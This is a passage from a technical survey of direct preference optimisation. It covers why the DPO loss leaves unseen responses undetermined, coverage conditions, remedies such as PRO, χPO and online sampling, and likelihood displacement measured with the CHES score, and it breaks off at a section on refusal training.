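Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call this problem likelihood underdetermination. If the log probabilities of both responses in a pair rise or fall by the same amount, the loss does not change. After supervised fine-tuning both responses are far more probable than meaningless text, and Guo and colleagues argue that forgetting tends to pull both down. Once the margin is wide the gradient is close to zero, so nothing pushes them back up. (A fall in the probability of preferred responses while the loss improves is known as likelihood displacement.)

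To find the cause, they split the loss into two parts. The split is easiest to see for one pair with margin m, where a fraction p of people prefer the first response. Because log σ(m) − log σ(−m) = m, the expected loss is

$$-p\log\sigma(m)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-m)=-\big(p-\tfrac12\big)\,m+\mathrm{KL}\big(\tfrac12\,\|\,\sigma(m)\big)+\ln 2$$

The first term on the right falls as the margin widens in the direction people prefer. The KL term measures the divergence between a fair coin and a coin that lands heads with probability σ(m). It is zero at m = 0 and grows as the margin widens in either direction.

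Guo and colleagues then average over all pairs of responses drawn from some distribution μ. Up to a constant, the DPO loss for a prompt becomes

$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[s(y)\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2\sim\mu}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\tfrac12\,\|\,\sigma(\hat r_\theta(y_1)-\hat r_\theta(y_2))\big)\Big]$$

where s(y) is the average probability that y beats another response from μ, minus one half. They call the first term the optimiser. It raises the log probability of each response that wins more than half the time and lowers that of each response that wins less, without reference to a particular rival. They call the second term the regulariser. It penalises differences in implicit reward between any two responses. If μ gives every response some probability, the regulariser is zero only when the policy equals the reference policy.

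Preference labels appear only in the optimiser term, so the regulariser can in principle be computed for responses that nobody has labelled. The standard loss evaluates both terms only on the dataset. The regulariser therefore depends only on the gap within each labelled pair, and nothing constrains that pair's probabilities relative to the rest of the distribution. In the four-response example, the KL term for A and B is 0.0015 under both policies. Summed over all six possible pairs, it is about 0.003 for Policy 1 and 0.075 for Policy 2, so the complete regulariser would distinguish the two policies.

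Guo and colleagues prove that, with the complete regulariser, every unlabelled response has the same ratio of policy probability to reference probability at any optimum. Responses that win more than they lose have a higher ratio, and those that lose more have a lower one. Policy 1 meets these conditions, with a ratio of 1 for C and D, 1.5 for A and 0.5 for B. Policy 2 does not, since its ratio is 1 for C but 8.2 for D, and only 0.15 for the winner, A.

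Computing the full regulariser would require summing over every possible response. The proposed method, PRO, instead treats all unlabelled responses as a single response, whose probability is one minus the total probability of the labelled responses. With one choice of settings, this is equivalent to running DPO with additional imaginary comparisons in which every labelled response ties with the combined one.

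The lump reduces the computation PRO needs, but it also limits how much of the problem PRO fixes. With realistic responses, the lump has almost all the probability before and after training, so its log-ratio stays near zero. The ties then hold the labelled responses near their reference probabilities but barely restrict which unlabelled responses gain. Guo and colleagues accept that PRO cannot distinguish between responses inside the lump. They argue that this matters less than the original problem, because most of these responses start out extremely improbable.

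They trained the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's dialogue data with β set to 0.1. Under DPO, responses became much longer during training and their win rate against the dataset's preferred responses fell, while under PRO both stayed roughly level. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback, a dataset of scored responses, and compared each method at its best β. PRO beat DPO by 6.06 to 5.52 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation scored by a language model, and by 29.0 to 19.2 on IFEval. On AlpacaEval 2, which measures win rates against another model's answers, PRO scored 20.2% and DPO 18.4% after a correction for length. Without the correction, PRO scored 19.6% and DPO 19.8%.

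These results fit the diagnosis but don't establish it. KTO learns from separate "good" and "bad" labels rather than from contrasts within pairs, so it should avoid likelihood underdetermination. Yet in the Pythia experiment its average response length rose from 114 to 236 and its win rate fell, so underdetermination cannot be the only cause of this kind of decline.

### A lower loss with worse output

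Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, give an example in which the DPO loss improves while the output gets worse. A prompt has three possible responses. People prefer y_a to y_b, and strongly prefer both to y_c. The reference policy produces only y_a and y_b, and produces y_a more often. All the training pairs are sampled from this policy, so the dataset never contains y_c.

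Consider a policy that widens the ratio of y_a to y_b but gives most of its probability to y_c. Suppose the reference probabilities are 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and the new ones are 0.09, 0.01 and 0.9. If y_a wins every comparison and β is 0.1, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.608, although nine answers in ten are now the response that people like least. (DPO's derivation rules out a reference probability of exactly zero, but a tiny positive one gives the same loss.)

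The pairs in this example come from the initial model, so sampling from that model does not by itself prevent the failure. Zhang and Ranganath therefore consider fully online training, in which one response in every pair comes from the current policy, the other comes from the initial model, and the true preference probabilities are known. In this second example, 90% of people prefer y_a to y_b and 60% prefer y_b to y_c. The initial model gives the three responses probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. With β at 1, two candidate policies compare as follows.

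| Probabilities of y_a, y_b, y_c | DPO loss | Win rate over initial model | KL from initial model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.07, 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| 0.56, 0.43, 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.86 |

The policy in the first row has the lower loss, but the other one wins slightly more often and stays slightly closer to the initial model. The loss measures how well the implicit rewards predict people's choices, not how good the policy's responses are. In theory DPO and RLHF have the same optimum, but before training reaches it, a lower DPO loss need not mean a better policy.

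The differences in the table are small, and the example proves only that such a reversal is possible. Zhang and Ranganath think reversals like this may explain why it can help to stop DPO training very early, or to choose between checkpoints by win rate instead of by loss on held-out pairs.

### How many comparisons would be enough

More comparisons can remove the ambiguity. If the policy can represent any distribution and the data give the preference probability for every pair of responses, all the reward differences are known. Probabilities must also sum to one, which fixes the remaining constant, so the optimum is unique.

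Comparisons can determine a single policy without covering every pair of responses. In the four-response example, suppose 52.7% of people prefer A to B, and people split evenly between B and C and between C and D. With β at 0.1, these three preference probabilities determine a single policy, about (0.67, 0.22, 0.06, 0.06). If each possible response is a point in a graph and each comparison is a line between two points, the lines must connect all the points to determine a single policy. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (Bong and Rinaldo, 2021) notes that if the graph falls into separate groups, no amount of data can rank a response in one group against a response in another.

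With a finite set of labels, a connected graph still does not guarantee a unique finite solution. If A wins every comparison, the Bradley–Terry likelihood keeps rising as A's reward goes to infinity. Bong and Rinaldo cite the exact condition, which Zermelo and Ford proved. A unique finite solution exists if and only if, for every way of dividing the items into two groups, each group contains an item that has beaten an item in the other.

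PRO's imaginary ties satisfy the Zermelo–Ford condition in the four-response example, because A beats B, B draws with the lump and the lump draws with A. An ordinary preference dataset often has two responses and one label per prompt. For each prompt, such a dataset leaves almost all possible responses unconnected, and it violates the condition even for the two that are connected.

Indirect comparisons also give less precise estimates. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, treat the graph as an electrical network in which each comparison is a wire of equal resistance. The leading term in their bound on the error in the estimated difference between two items grows with the square root of the resistance between them. This term is three times as large for two items joined only by a chain of nine comparisons as for two items joined only by a single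 comparison.

### What the reward model adds

A reward model learns from the same pairs, so in the four-response example its score for D is an extrapolation. RLHF uses that score whenever the policy produces D.

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 1, B and C a score of 0, and D a score of −1. With β at 0.1, the RLHF objective is 0.49 for Policy 1 and −0.92 for Policy 2, so training would move away from Policy 2. If the reward model mistakenly gives D a score of 2, the objective is 0.79 for Policy 1 and 1.54 for Policy 2, and training would move towards Policy 2. The KL penalty does little to prevent this, since it lowers the objective by only 0.14 more for Policy 2 than for Policy 1. Scoring fresh samples therefore helps to the extent that the reward model extrapolates correctly.

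In *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) assume Bradley–Terry labels and a family of policies that includes the optimal one. Under further technical conditions, they prove that DPO's shortfall on the RLHF objective shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of labelled comparisons. They also prove a lower bound of the same form, on average over possible true rewards, for any method that uses those labels to pick a policy from that family, including methods that fit a reward model first. Real networks may not meet the assumptions, and a separate reward model may then generalise better or worse than DPO's implicit one.

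Scoring fresh samples also makes optimisation harder. Zhang and Ranganath compared SFT, DPO and RLHF on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, using a trained judge for both the labels and the evaluation. On the OpenAssistant dataset, DPO with a strong penalty performed about as well as theory predicted, while RLHF fell well short. RLHF did worse when the researchers replaced its learned reward model with the judge, so errors in the reward model were not the main cause. Across the RLHF variants they tried, how well training had minimised the loss was a better predictor of win rate than the choice of objective.

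### Side effects through shared weights

Policies 1 and 2 have the same loss, but the training procedure might still lead to one rather than the other. Suppose each response has its own logit, the number that the model converts into a probability. The gradient for the pair raises A's logit, lowers B's by the same amount and leaves those of C and D unchanged. Gradient descent from the reference policy reaches a loss of 0.640 at about (0.62, 0.21, 0.09, 0.09), which is close to Policy 1 and has a KL divergence of 0.11 nats. Training could reach Policy 2 only if changing the logits of A and B also raised D's.

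Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that a response absent from the data gets no update, but their proof assumes that each response's log-ratio can be adjusted separately. A real language model computes all its probabilities with the same weights, so changing the probability of one response also changes the probabilities of others with similar wording or content.

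DPO depends on these side effects. Users' prompts are rarely in the training data, so without shared weights, training would hardly affect the answers users get. The transfer from Reddit posts to news articles that Rafailov and colleagues tested relies on the same side effects.

Shared weights can also produce the wrong result even when the data cover every response. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) constructs an example with three responses, unlimited Bradley–Terry data and a policy with too few parameters to fit all the preferences. Depending on how often each pair appears in the data, DPO can move the policy in the desired direction, the opposite direction or perhaps not at all. A fully flexible policy would have the same optimum for any mix of pairs that connects all the responses.

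For a model with shared weights, the comparisons may leave some changes to its parameters undetermined. Han, Goyal and Ma show that this happens, however many labels one collects, when the candidate responses to a prompt are nearly identical in the features the model uses. The loss of a nonlinear model may have several minima, so for the general case they have to assume that it has only one.

They use the same theory to choose which pairs to label. In a simulation with a very uneven reference policy, drawing pairs in proportion to the reference probabilities gave poor results that barely improved with more labels. Choosing pairs for the information they would provide gave much better results, and even with uniformly random pairs the results improved steadily as labels were added. They also trained Pythia-2.8B on half of the 160,800 pairs in Anthropic's dialogue data, and GPT-4.1 compared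 the model's responses with the dataset's preferred ones. At all three sampling temperatures they tried, the model's win rate was higher when their method had selected the half than when the selection was arbitrary.

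## Responses missing from the data

Preference pairs leave out almost everything a language model might write, so training can favour responses that nobody has judged. *Coverage* is how well the data represent the responses the trained policy might produce. The concept comes from offline reinforcement learning, the study of learning from a fixed record of past decisions.

### Global and partial coverage

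Theoretical work on coverage usually assumes that the reference policy generated both responses in every pair. The ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) then compares how often the trained policy produces a response with how often the data would contain it. A ratio of 1,000 means the trained policy produces a response 1,000 times as often as the reference policy does, so the data hardly cover that response.

*Global coverage* holds if a constant C bounds this ratio for every prompt, every response and every policy that training could return:

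$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C$$

If training could return a policy that always gives the same answer, the condition requires the reference policy to give that answer a probability of at least 1/C. For a typical 200-token response, a language model can meet this condition only if C is at least 10¹⁹, which is too large to be useful.

*Partial coverage* requires the bound to hold only for policies whose KL divergence from the reference policy is within some limit. In the four-response example, a limit of 1 nat would include Policy 1 but not Policy 2.

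### Why DPO needs the stronger condition

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Importance of Online Data* that DPO needs global coverage to guarantee a good policy, while partial coverage is enough for RLHF if the reward model's scores are bounded.

The proof for DPO uses three responses. The reference policy produces y₁ and y₂ but never y₃. Suppose training brings the implicit rewards of y₁ and y₂ within 0.01 of the true ones. Both could still be 0.01 too low. With β at 0.1, each response's probability would then be exp(−0.1), or 0.905, times what it should be. Together y₁ and y₂ would have 90.5% of the probability, and the other 9.5% would have to go to y₃. Because the reference policy never produces y₃, the KL divergence would be infinite and the RLHF objective would be minus infinity. The DPO loss doesn't reflect this, since y₃ is in no pair.

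A real language model gives every string some probability, so the divergence would be finite. If the reference probability of y₃ were 10⁻¹⁹, the 9.5% would add about 3.9 nats to the divergence and subtract 0.39 from the objective. Probability would still move to y₃, and the harm would depend on the content of that response.

For RLHF, suppose the reward model is equally accurate on samples from the reference policy and its scores always lie between −R and R. The optimal policy must do at least as well on the objective as the reference policy, which has no KL penalty. Its average score can be at most 2R higher, so its KL divergence from the reference policy cannot exceed 2R/β. Partial coverage up to that divergence is therefore enough.

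Song and colleagues point out that RLHF would fail on the same example if the reward model could give y₃ an unlimited score, though developers commonly clip or normalise rewards. Even when scores are bounded, the guarantee is weak. If R is 1 and β is 0.1, the limit is 20 nats, and a policy within that limit can make a response 485 million times as likely as it was.

A proposed repair called HyPO keeps the DPO loss on the labelled pairs and adds a KL penalty estimated from fresh samples of the policy, which need no labels or reward model. HyPO was compared with DPO on the Reddit summarisation task, with GPT-4 as judge and three runs per method. For a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, HyPO raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5% and lowered the KL divergence from 69 to 49 nats. For a 1.4-billion-parameter model, it raised the win rate from 42.2% to 46.4% and lowered the divergence from 45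 to 27 nats. HyPO still had a lower win rate than published PPO results on this task.

### DPO against PPO in 2024

Two months earlier, *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) had made a similar argument. In its example, the reference policy again splits its probability between y₁ and y₂, and the only pair prefers y₁ to y₂. The DPO loss is then ln(1 + (b/a)^β), where a and b are the new probabilities of y₁ and y₂. This is zero, its minimum, whenever b is zero, so DPO could return a policy that gives y₁ a probability of 0.1 and the unseen y₃ a probability of 0.9. The exact RLHF optimum cannot include y₃, because the reference policy gives it zero probability. The example requires y₁ to win every comparison, which implies an infinite reward gap. The proof by Song and colleagues does not require this.

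To see whether training would produce such policies, Xu and colleagues trained small networks on an artificial problem with eight prompts and eight possible responses. DPO raised the probability of one unseen response from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some unseen responses, but PPO's KL penalty kept their probabilities low.

They then compared the methods on real tasks. They used the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 for dialogue and safety, and the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama for programming. Iterative DPO, which appears in the table below, trains on labelled samples from the model itself.

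| Task and measure | SFT | DPO, fixed pairs | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue: score from a separate reward model | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| Safety: share of safe responses | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| APPS, introductory problems: solved within 5 attempts | 38.6% | – | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| APPS, competition problems: solved within 5 attempts | 3.9% | – | 3.7% | 9.1% |
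| CodeContests: solved with 10 submissions chosen from 1,000 samples | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

In direct comparisons of the dialogue responses, GPT-4 rated PPO's better than ordinary DPO's in 42% of cases and worse in 30%, and the rest were ties.

DPO's safety result depended heavily on the data. Starting from a model fine-tuned on general instructions, DPO produced safe responses 55.4% of the time. Fine-tuning first on safe responses from the preference dataset raised this to 71.8%. Dropping pairs with two unsafe responses raised it to 80.8%. Also dropping pairs with two safe responses raised it to 95.8%, but made the model much less helpful.

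On CodeContests, DPO trained the model on fixed pairs of correct and incorrect programs, and the model then wrote many meaningless fragments. PPO rewarded the model when its own programs passed the tests, so the two methods differed in their data as well as their loss. But missing responses cannot be the whole explanation, because on APPS, iterative DPO also trained the model on its own programs, labelled by the same kind of tests, and still did worse than SFT.

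PPO's lead also depended on careful tuning. Basic PPO with a batch size of 64 solved 18.0% of the introductory APPS problems, less than half the SFT score. Normalising the advantages, using larger batches and gradually updating the reference policy raised the score to 44.4%.

These results are from early 2024 and from models that are now obsolete, and later comparisons are less one-sided. Pan and colleagues cite several 2024 studies in which DPO was more sensitive than PPO to data quality. In Zhang and Ranganath's 2025 experiments, however, RLHF fell further short of its theoretical performance than DPO did. In *Apertus 1.5* (2026), online DPO scored about the same on IFEval as reinforcement learning with automatic checkers, and both scored well above DPO on fixed pairs. The newer results are therefore better evidence against relying on fixed pairs than against the DPO loss.

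### Chi-squared preference optimisation

Fresh samples cost computing time, and some developers have only a fixed dataset. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that a stronger penalty would make better use of it. The KL divergence averages the log of the ratio π/π_ref, so a response that has become 1,000 times as likely adds only 6.9 before averaging. Up to a constant and a scaling, the chi-squared (χ²) divergence averages the ratio itself:

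$$C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

This average limits the error, on samples from π, of a reward learned from the reference policy's samples. If the learned reward has a mean squared error of ε on the reference policy's samples, its average error on samples from π is at most √(C(π)·ε), by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. A penalty on C(π) therefore discourages the policy from moving towards responses whose learned reward may be badly wrong. Reinforcement learning researchers call this principle pessimism.

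The method, χPO, adds the χ² penalty to the KL penalty instead of replacing it. With the χ² penalty alone, the optimal policy can give some responses a probability of exactly zero, and the step from policy back to reward in DPO's derivation then fails. The KL term prevents this. With both penalties, the derivation gives a loss that differs from DPO's in one line (apart from a limit on extreme margins):

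$$m=\beta\big[\phi(z_w)-\phi(z_l)\big],\qquad \phi(z)=z+\log z,\qquad z=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

DPO uses log z where χPO uses φ(z). Suppose β is 0.1 and only the preferred response's probability changes. To raise the margin by 1, DPO must make that response 22,000 times as likely, while χPO needs to make it only 8.8 times as likely.

Huang and colleagues prove that, with a suitable β, χPO's shortfall in reward relative to any policy π\* shrinks in proportion to √(C(π\*)/n), where n is the number of pairs. χPO can therefore perform nearly as well as the best policy that the data cover well, even if training could have returned many policies that the data cover badly. DPO has no such guarantee, because its error can depend on the worst-covered policy. The proof assumes Bradley–Terry labels and a network that can represent the optimal policy. If the network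 can't represent that policy, DPO can fail even with full coverage. Huang and colleagues also prove that no method can achieve this kind of guarantee if preferences need not come from a single reward function.

Huang and colleagues give an example in which the reference policy assigns 50% probability to a decent answer, 5% to each of two rare answers, and 40% to a poor answer. The true rewards are 0.5 for the decent answer, 1 for one rare answer, and 0 for the other rare answer and the poor one. The model has all the correct information except which rare answer is the good one. Suppose that none of the ten training pairs contains either rare answer and that the model assigns the reward of 1 to the wrong one. With β at 0.1, DPO's policy gives the bad rare answer 94% of the time, and the average true reward falls from the reference policy's 0.30 to 0.03. χPO's policy gives that answer 26% of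 the time and has an average reward of 0.36. A larger β helps DPO, but its average reward never exceeds about 0.34. That is only slightly below χPO's, but Huang and colleagues show that DPO's remaining shortfall shrinks much more slowly than χPO's as the dataset grows.

They also trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on the Reddit summarisation data, with GPT-4o as judge. The win rates are averages over three runs.

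| β | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The difference between χPO and DPO is within the margin of error at DPO's usual settings (top row). χPO helps when training runs too long or β is too small, so it may be most useful to developers who lack the resources to tune these settings. The evidence comes from one small model on one task.

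### Training on the policy's own samples

A more common remedy is to keep collecting pairs as the policy changes, as online DPO does. In each round of iterative DPO, the developer trains on one large set of newly labelled pairs, then samples responses for the next set from the updated policy. Between rounds, the developer either keeps the original reference policy or replaces it with the latest policy.

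Strictly on-policy DPO samples new pairs from the current policy for every batch. If the policy starts to favour a bad response that the original data lacked, that response will soon appear in a pair and lose. A good response that the policy almost never produces will probably stay missing from the data.

*The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* (Shi, Zhou and Du, 2025) explains the benefit by bounding the current policy's shortfall on the RLHF objective. The shortfall is at most the average error in the policy's implicit reward gaps between two responses, one sampled from the optimal policy and the other from the current one. Errors on responses that neither policy produces don't affect the bound. The optimal policy is unknown, so only the current one can be sampled.

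Shi and colleagues also ask which pairs make training converge fastest, in an idealised setting where each response has its own logit and the gradients are exact. If every pair is equally likely, the error in any reward gap after T updates is at most 0.588^T. Their proposed sampler draws some pairs uniformly and, for the rest, favours a high implicit reward for one response and a low one for the other. This lowers the bound to 0.611 raised to the power 2^T − 1. After five updates the two bounds are 0.07 and about 2 × 10⁻⁷. The logistic function is flattest where the reward gap is wide, so errors on those pairs shrink slowly, and sampling them more often compensates. With noisy gradients, they prove only that the error falls to a level proportional to the noise.

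For real models, mixing the logits of the policy and the reference policy approximates this sampler. The experiments used three rounds of training on two sets of prompts and measured win rates over the reference policy on test prompts.

| Source of the responses | Safe-RLHF prompts | Iterative-Prompt prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 73.3% | 79.0% |
| Current policy | 78.3% | 83.5% |
| Proposed sampler | 80.7% | 84.4% |

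Switching to the current policy's responses produced most of the gain. The same reward model labelled the training pairs and scored the results, so these figures don't show whether people would notice the improvement.

### The quality of the preferred response

Fresh samples help less if none of them is good. Pan and colleagues tested whether the chosen or the rejected response in a pair matters more, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had been through SFT only. For each prompt, they took five responses, ranked them with a reward model and built pairs from different ranks. The scores below are length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 scores for the UltraFeedback prompts. The model scored 12.7 before DPO.

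| Preferred response | Dispreferred response | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 36.5 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 |
| Best | High | 33.6 |

Replacing the best preferred response with a low-ranked one lowered the score by 10.7 points, while changing the dispreferred response lowered it by at most 2.9. A better preferred response also widens the quality gap between the two responses, so Pan and colleagues ran further tests to separate the effects. Better preferred responses added 7.1 to 8.7 points when the gap was held roughly constant, while a wider gap added only 0.8 to 1.4 when the preferred responses were held fixed. The pattern was much weaker on other benchmarks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all seven combinations scored between 78.6 and 80.8.

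They also examined a form of online DPO in which a strong source supplies fixed preferred responses and the current policy generates the dispreferred ones. When β is small, every pair has a weight of about one half. The downward pushes on the policy's own samples then cancel on average, because the probabilities sum to one. Training is therefore approximately SFT on the preferred responses with a weak KL penalty. In the experiment, this form of DPO scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 35.8 for further SFT on the same preferred responses.

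This result seems to conflict with *Olmo 3*, where DPO helped but further SFT on the preferred answers made the model worse. The likely reason is that the Olmo model could already write answers at least as good as those, whereas Pan and colleagues' model could still improve a lot through imitation. The preferred response probably matters most when it is clearly better than what the policy can already write.

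Pan and colleagues also found that on-policy data helped more when the preferred responses were good. They mixed in pairs whose dispreferred responses came from the model itself. A 10% share of these pairs raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 34.5 to 39.4 with good preferred responses, but only from 25.8 to 27.7 with poor ones. Doubling the share to 20% brought no further gain.

### Oscillation and concentration over many rounds

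Repeated sampling creates a feedback loop, because each policy helps to produce the data for the next. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) analyse this loop in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*. Most of their analysis concerns identity preference optimisation (IPO), a relative of DPO whose optimum has a simple formula:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{new}}(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\big(w(y)/\beta\big)$$

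Here w(y) is the average probability that y beats a response from the sampling distribution. DPO reportedly behaves in qualitatively the same way.

Two settings control the loop. A share λ of the sampled responses comes from the current policy, and the rest come from a fixed source. The number α sets how closely the reference policy follows the current one. The reference policy never changes when α is 0, and the latest policy replaces it every round when α is 1.

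Oscillation can occur when preferences form a cycle. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability ½ + a. The balanced policy gives each response a third of the probability, but small departures from it grow if

$$\alpha^2+\frac{\lambda^2a^2}{3\beta^2}>1$$

When β is 0.1, preferences are 70% to 30% and all samples come from the current policy, the left side is at least 1.33. The policy then shifts towards A, B and C in turn, even if the reference policy never changes. If the reference policy stays fixed and half the samples come from a fixed, even mixture of the three responses, the left side falls to 0.33 and the balanced policy is stable.

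The policy becomes concentrated when preferences are consistent. Suppose the responses have a clear ranking, and preferences get stronger the further apart two responses are in it, as under the Bradley–Terry model. If the latest policy becomes the reference policy every round, all the probability eventually goes to the top response, because each DPO round that reaches its optimum multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β) again. Ten rounds with β at 0.1 therefore have the same effect as one round with β at 0.01. Keeping α below 1 prevents complete collapse, but the policy still becomes more concentrated as λ/(β(1 − α)) grows.

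Chen and colleagues tested these predictions on preferences built from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings of model responses. They took four responses per prompt, picked a rating criterion at random for each pair, and turned the difference in ratings into a preference probability. This gave 118 sets of preferences with cycles and 4,924 with the kind of consistent ranking described above. Over 3,000 simulated rounds, a larger α or λ/β led to stronger oscillation on average in the cyclic sets and greater concentration in the ranked ones.

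These simulations applied the IPO formula to four responses with known preference probabilities and did not train a language model. Choosing a new criterion for each pair may also have created cycles that would not appear if one person judged all four responses. The concentration result is probably more relevant in practice, because published recipes use far fewer than 3,000 rounds and concentration begins with the first few changes of reference policy. It also does not require a cycle.

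## When the preferred response becomes less likely

The DPO loss can improve while the preferred response loses probability. In the earlier table of worked values, log-ratios of +1 and −2 gave a margin of 0.3 with β at 0.1. Log-ratios of −1 and −4 also give a margin of 0.1 × (−1 + 4) = 0.3, so the loss is the same, 0.554. But the preferred response is now 37% as likely as under the reference policy, and the dispreferred response has fallen to 2% of its former probability. The probability these two lost must have gone to other responses.

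*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) defines likelihood displacement as a fall in the average log probability of the preferred responses while training lowers the loss. Displacement is *benign* if the responses that become more likely are as good as the preferred one, for example because they reword it, and *catastrophic* if they are much worse.

### One prompt and one-word answers

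Earlier papers had suggested that displacement was caused by limited model capacity, many training pairs, responses of many tokens, or the SFT stage before DPO. To test whether any of these is necessary, Razin and colleagues used prompts that asked whether the model agreed with a statement and had one-token answers. After one pass of SFT on the preferred answers, they ran DPO on a single randomly chosen prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

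| Model | Preferred over dispreferred | Probability of preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Variants of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | A variant of "no"; "Yes" and its variants |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Variants of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Variants of "no"; "yes", "Yeah" |
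| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Variants of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Variants of "sure"; "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

The largest fall in the preferred response's probability, from 0.99 to 0.03, was harmless because the tokens that gained were other ways of writing "Yes", with a lowercase "y" or a leading space. The harmful cases were those where the preferred and rejected responses had similar meanings. For example, training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" often made "Yes" much more likely.

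Displacement also occurred without the SFT stage and when IPO replaced DPO, so none of the suspected causes is necessary for it. However, Razin and colleagues show that additional training pairs can make displacement worse.

### Embedding geometry and the CHES score

To predict the next token, a language model first turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the *hidden embedding* h. Every token z in the vocabulary has a list of the same length, its *unembedding* W_z. The model then computes each token's logit as the inner product ⟨W_z, h⟩, multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. When the responses are single tokens, a DPO update moves h in the direction of the preferred token's unembedding minus the dispreferred token's unembedding.

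The preferred response can become less likely even in a very small example. Suppose each unembedding is a single number, −1 for "Yes", 1 for "No" and 1.5 for "Never". With h at 0, all three logits are 0 and each token has a probability of one third. Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" moves h in the direction 1 − 1.5, which is negative. At h = −1 the logits are 1, −1 and −1.5, and the probabilities are 82% for "Yes", 11% for "No" and 7% for "Never". The loss has improved because "No" is now more likely than "Never", but both have become less likely and most of the probability has gone to "Yes". This happens because the unembeddings of "No" and "Never" are both positive, so making h negative lowers both logits.

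This example holds the unembeddings fixed. The analysis by Razin and colleagues lets them change as well, and treats the hidden embeddings as free parameters instead of outputs of a network. They prove that the preferred token's log probability changes more negatively the larger this sum is:

$$\langle W_{y_w},W_{y_l}\rangle+\sum_{z\neq y_w,y_l}\pi_\theta(z\mid x)\,\langle W_z,\;W_{y_w}-W_{y_l}\rangle$$

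The first term is large when the two tokens have similar unembeddings. The second is large when other likely tokens lie in the direction of the update. The tokens that lie furthest in that direction also gain the most.

With longer responses, the hidden embeddings at every position matter too. To measure their similarity, Razin and colleagues define the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES:

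$$\mathrm{CHES}_x(y_w,y_l)=\langle S_w,S_l\rangle-\lVert S_w\rVert^2,\qquad S_w=\sum_{k=1}^{|y_w|}h_{x,\,y_{w,<k}},\quad S_l=\sum_{k=1}^{|y_l|}h_{x,\,y_{l,<k}}$$

Each sum is over the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts the tokens of one response. A higher score means the two responses are more similar, and the theory predicts more displacement. The exact theorem multiplies each inner product by a coefficient between −2 and 2. CHES sets all these coefficients to one because they were mostly positive in practice. A developer can score a dataset with one forward pass over it.

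To test the score, they took five subsets of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, ranging from the lowest scores to the highest, and trained three models on each subset separately. For all three models, ranking the subsets by score gave the same order as ranking them by displacement. The preferred responses became more likely after training on the lowest-scoring pairs and much less likely after training on the highest-scoring ones. Two other measures of similarity did not predict displacement: the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, and the inner product of their final hidden embeddings.

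Length may explain part of this success. If every hidden embedding were the same unit vector, the score would be |y_w| × (|y_l| − |y_w|). It would be 10,000 for a preferred response of 100 tokens and a dispreferred one of 200, and −20,000 with the lengths swapped. Real embeddings differ, but over 99% of their inner products were positive for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, and in high-scoring pairs the dispreferred response was often the longer one. A length-normalised version therefore uses the average hidden embedding of each response instead of the sum.

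### Refusal training that reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues then looked for damage in a realistic task, training models to refuse unsafe requests. They started from Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most of the requests in the SORRY-Bench benchmark. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. Refusals were preferred to non-refusals, and a reward model chose between two responses of the same kind.

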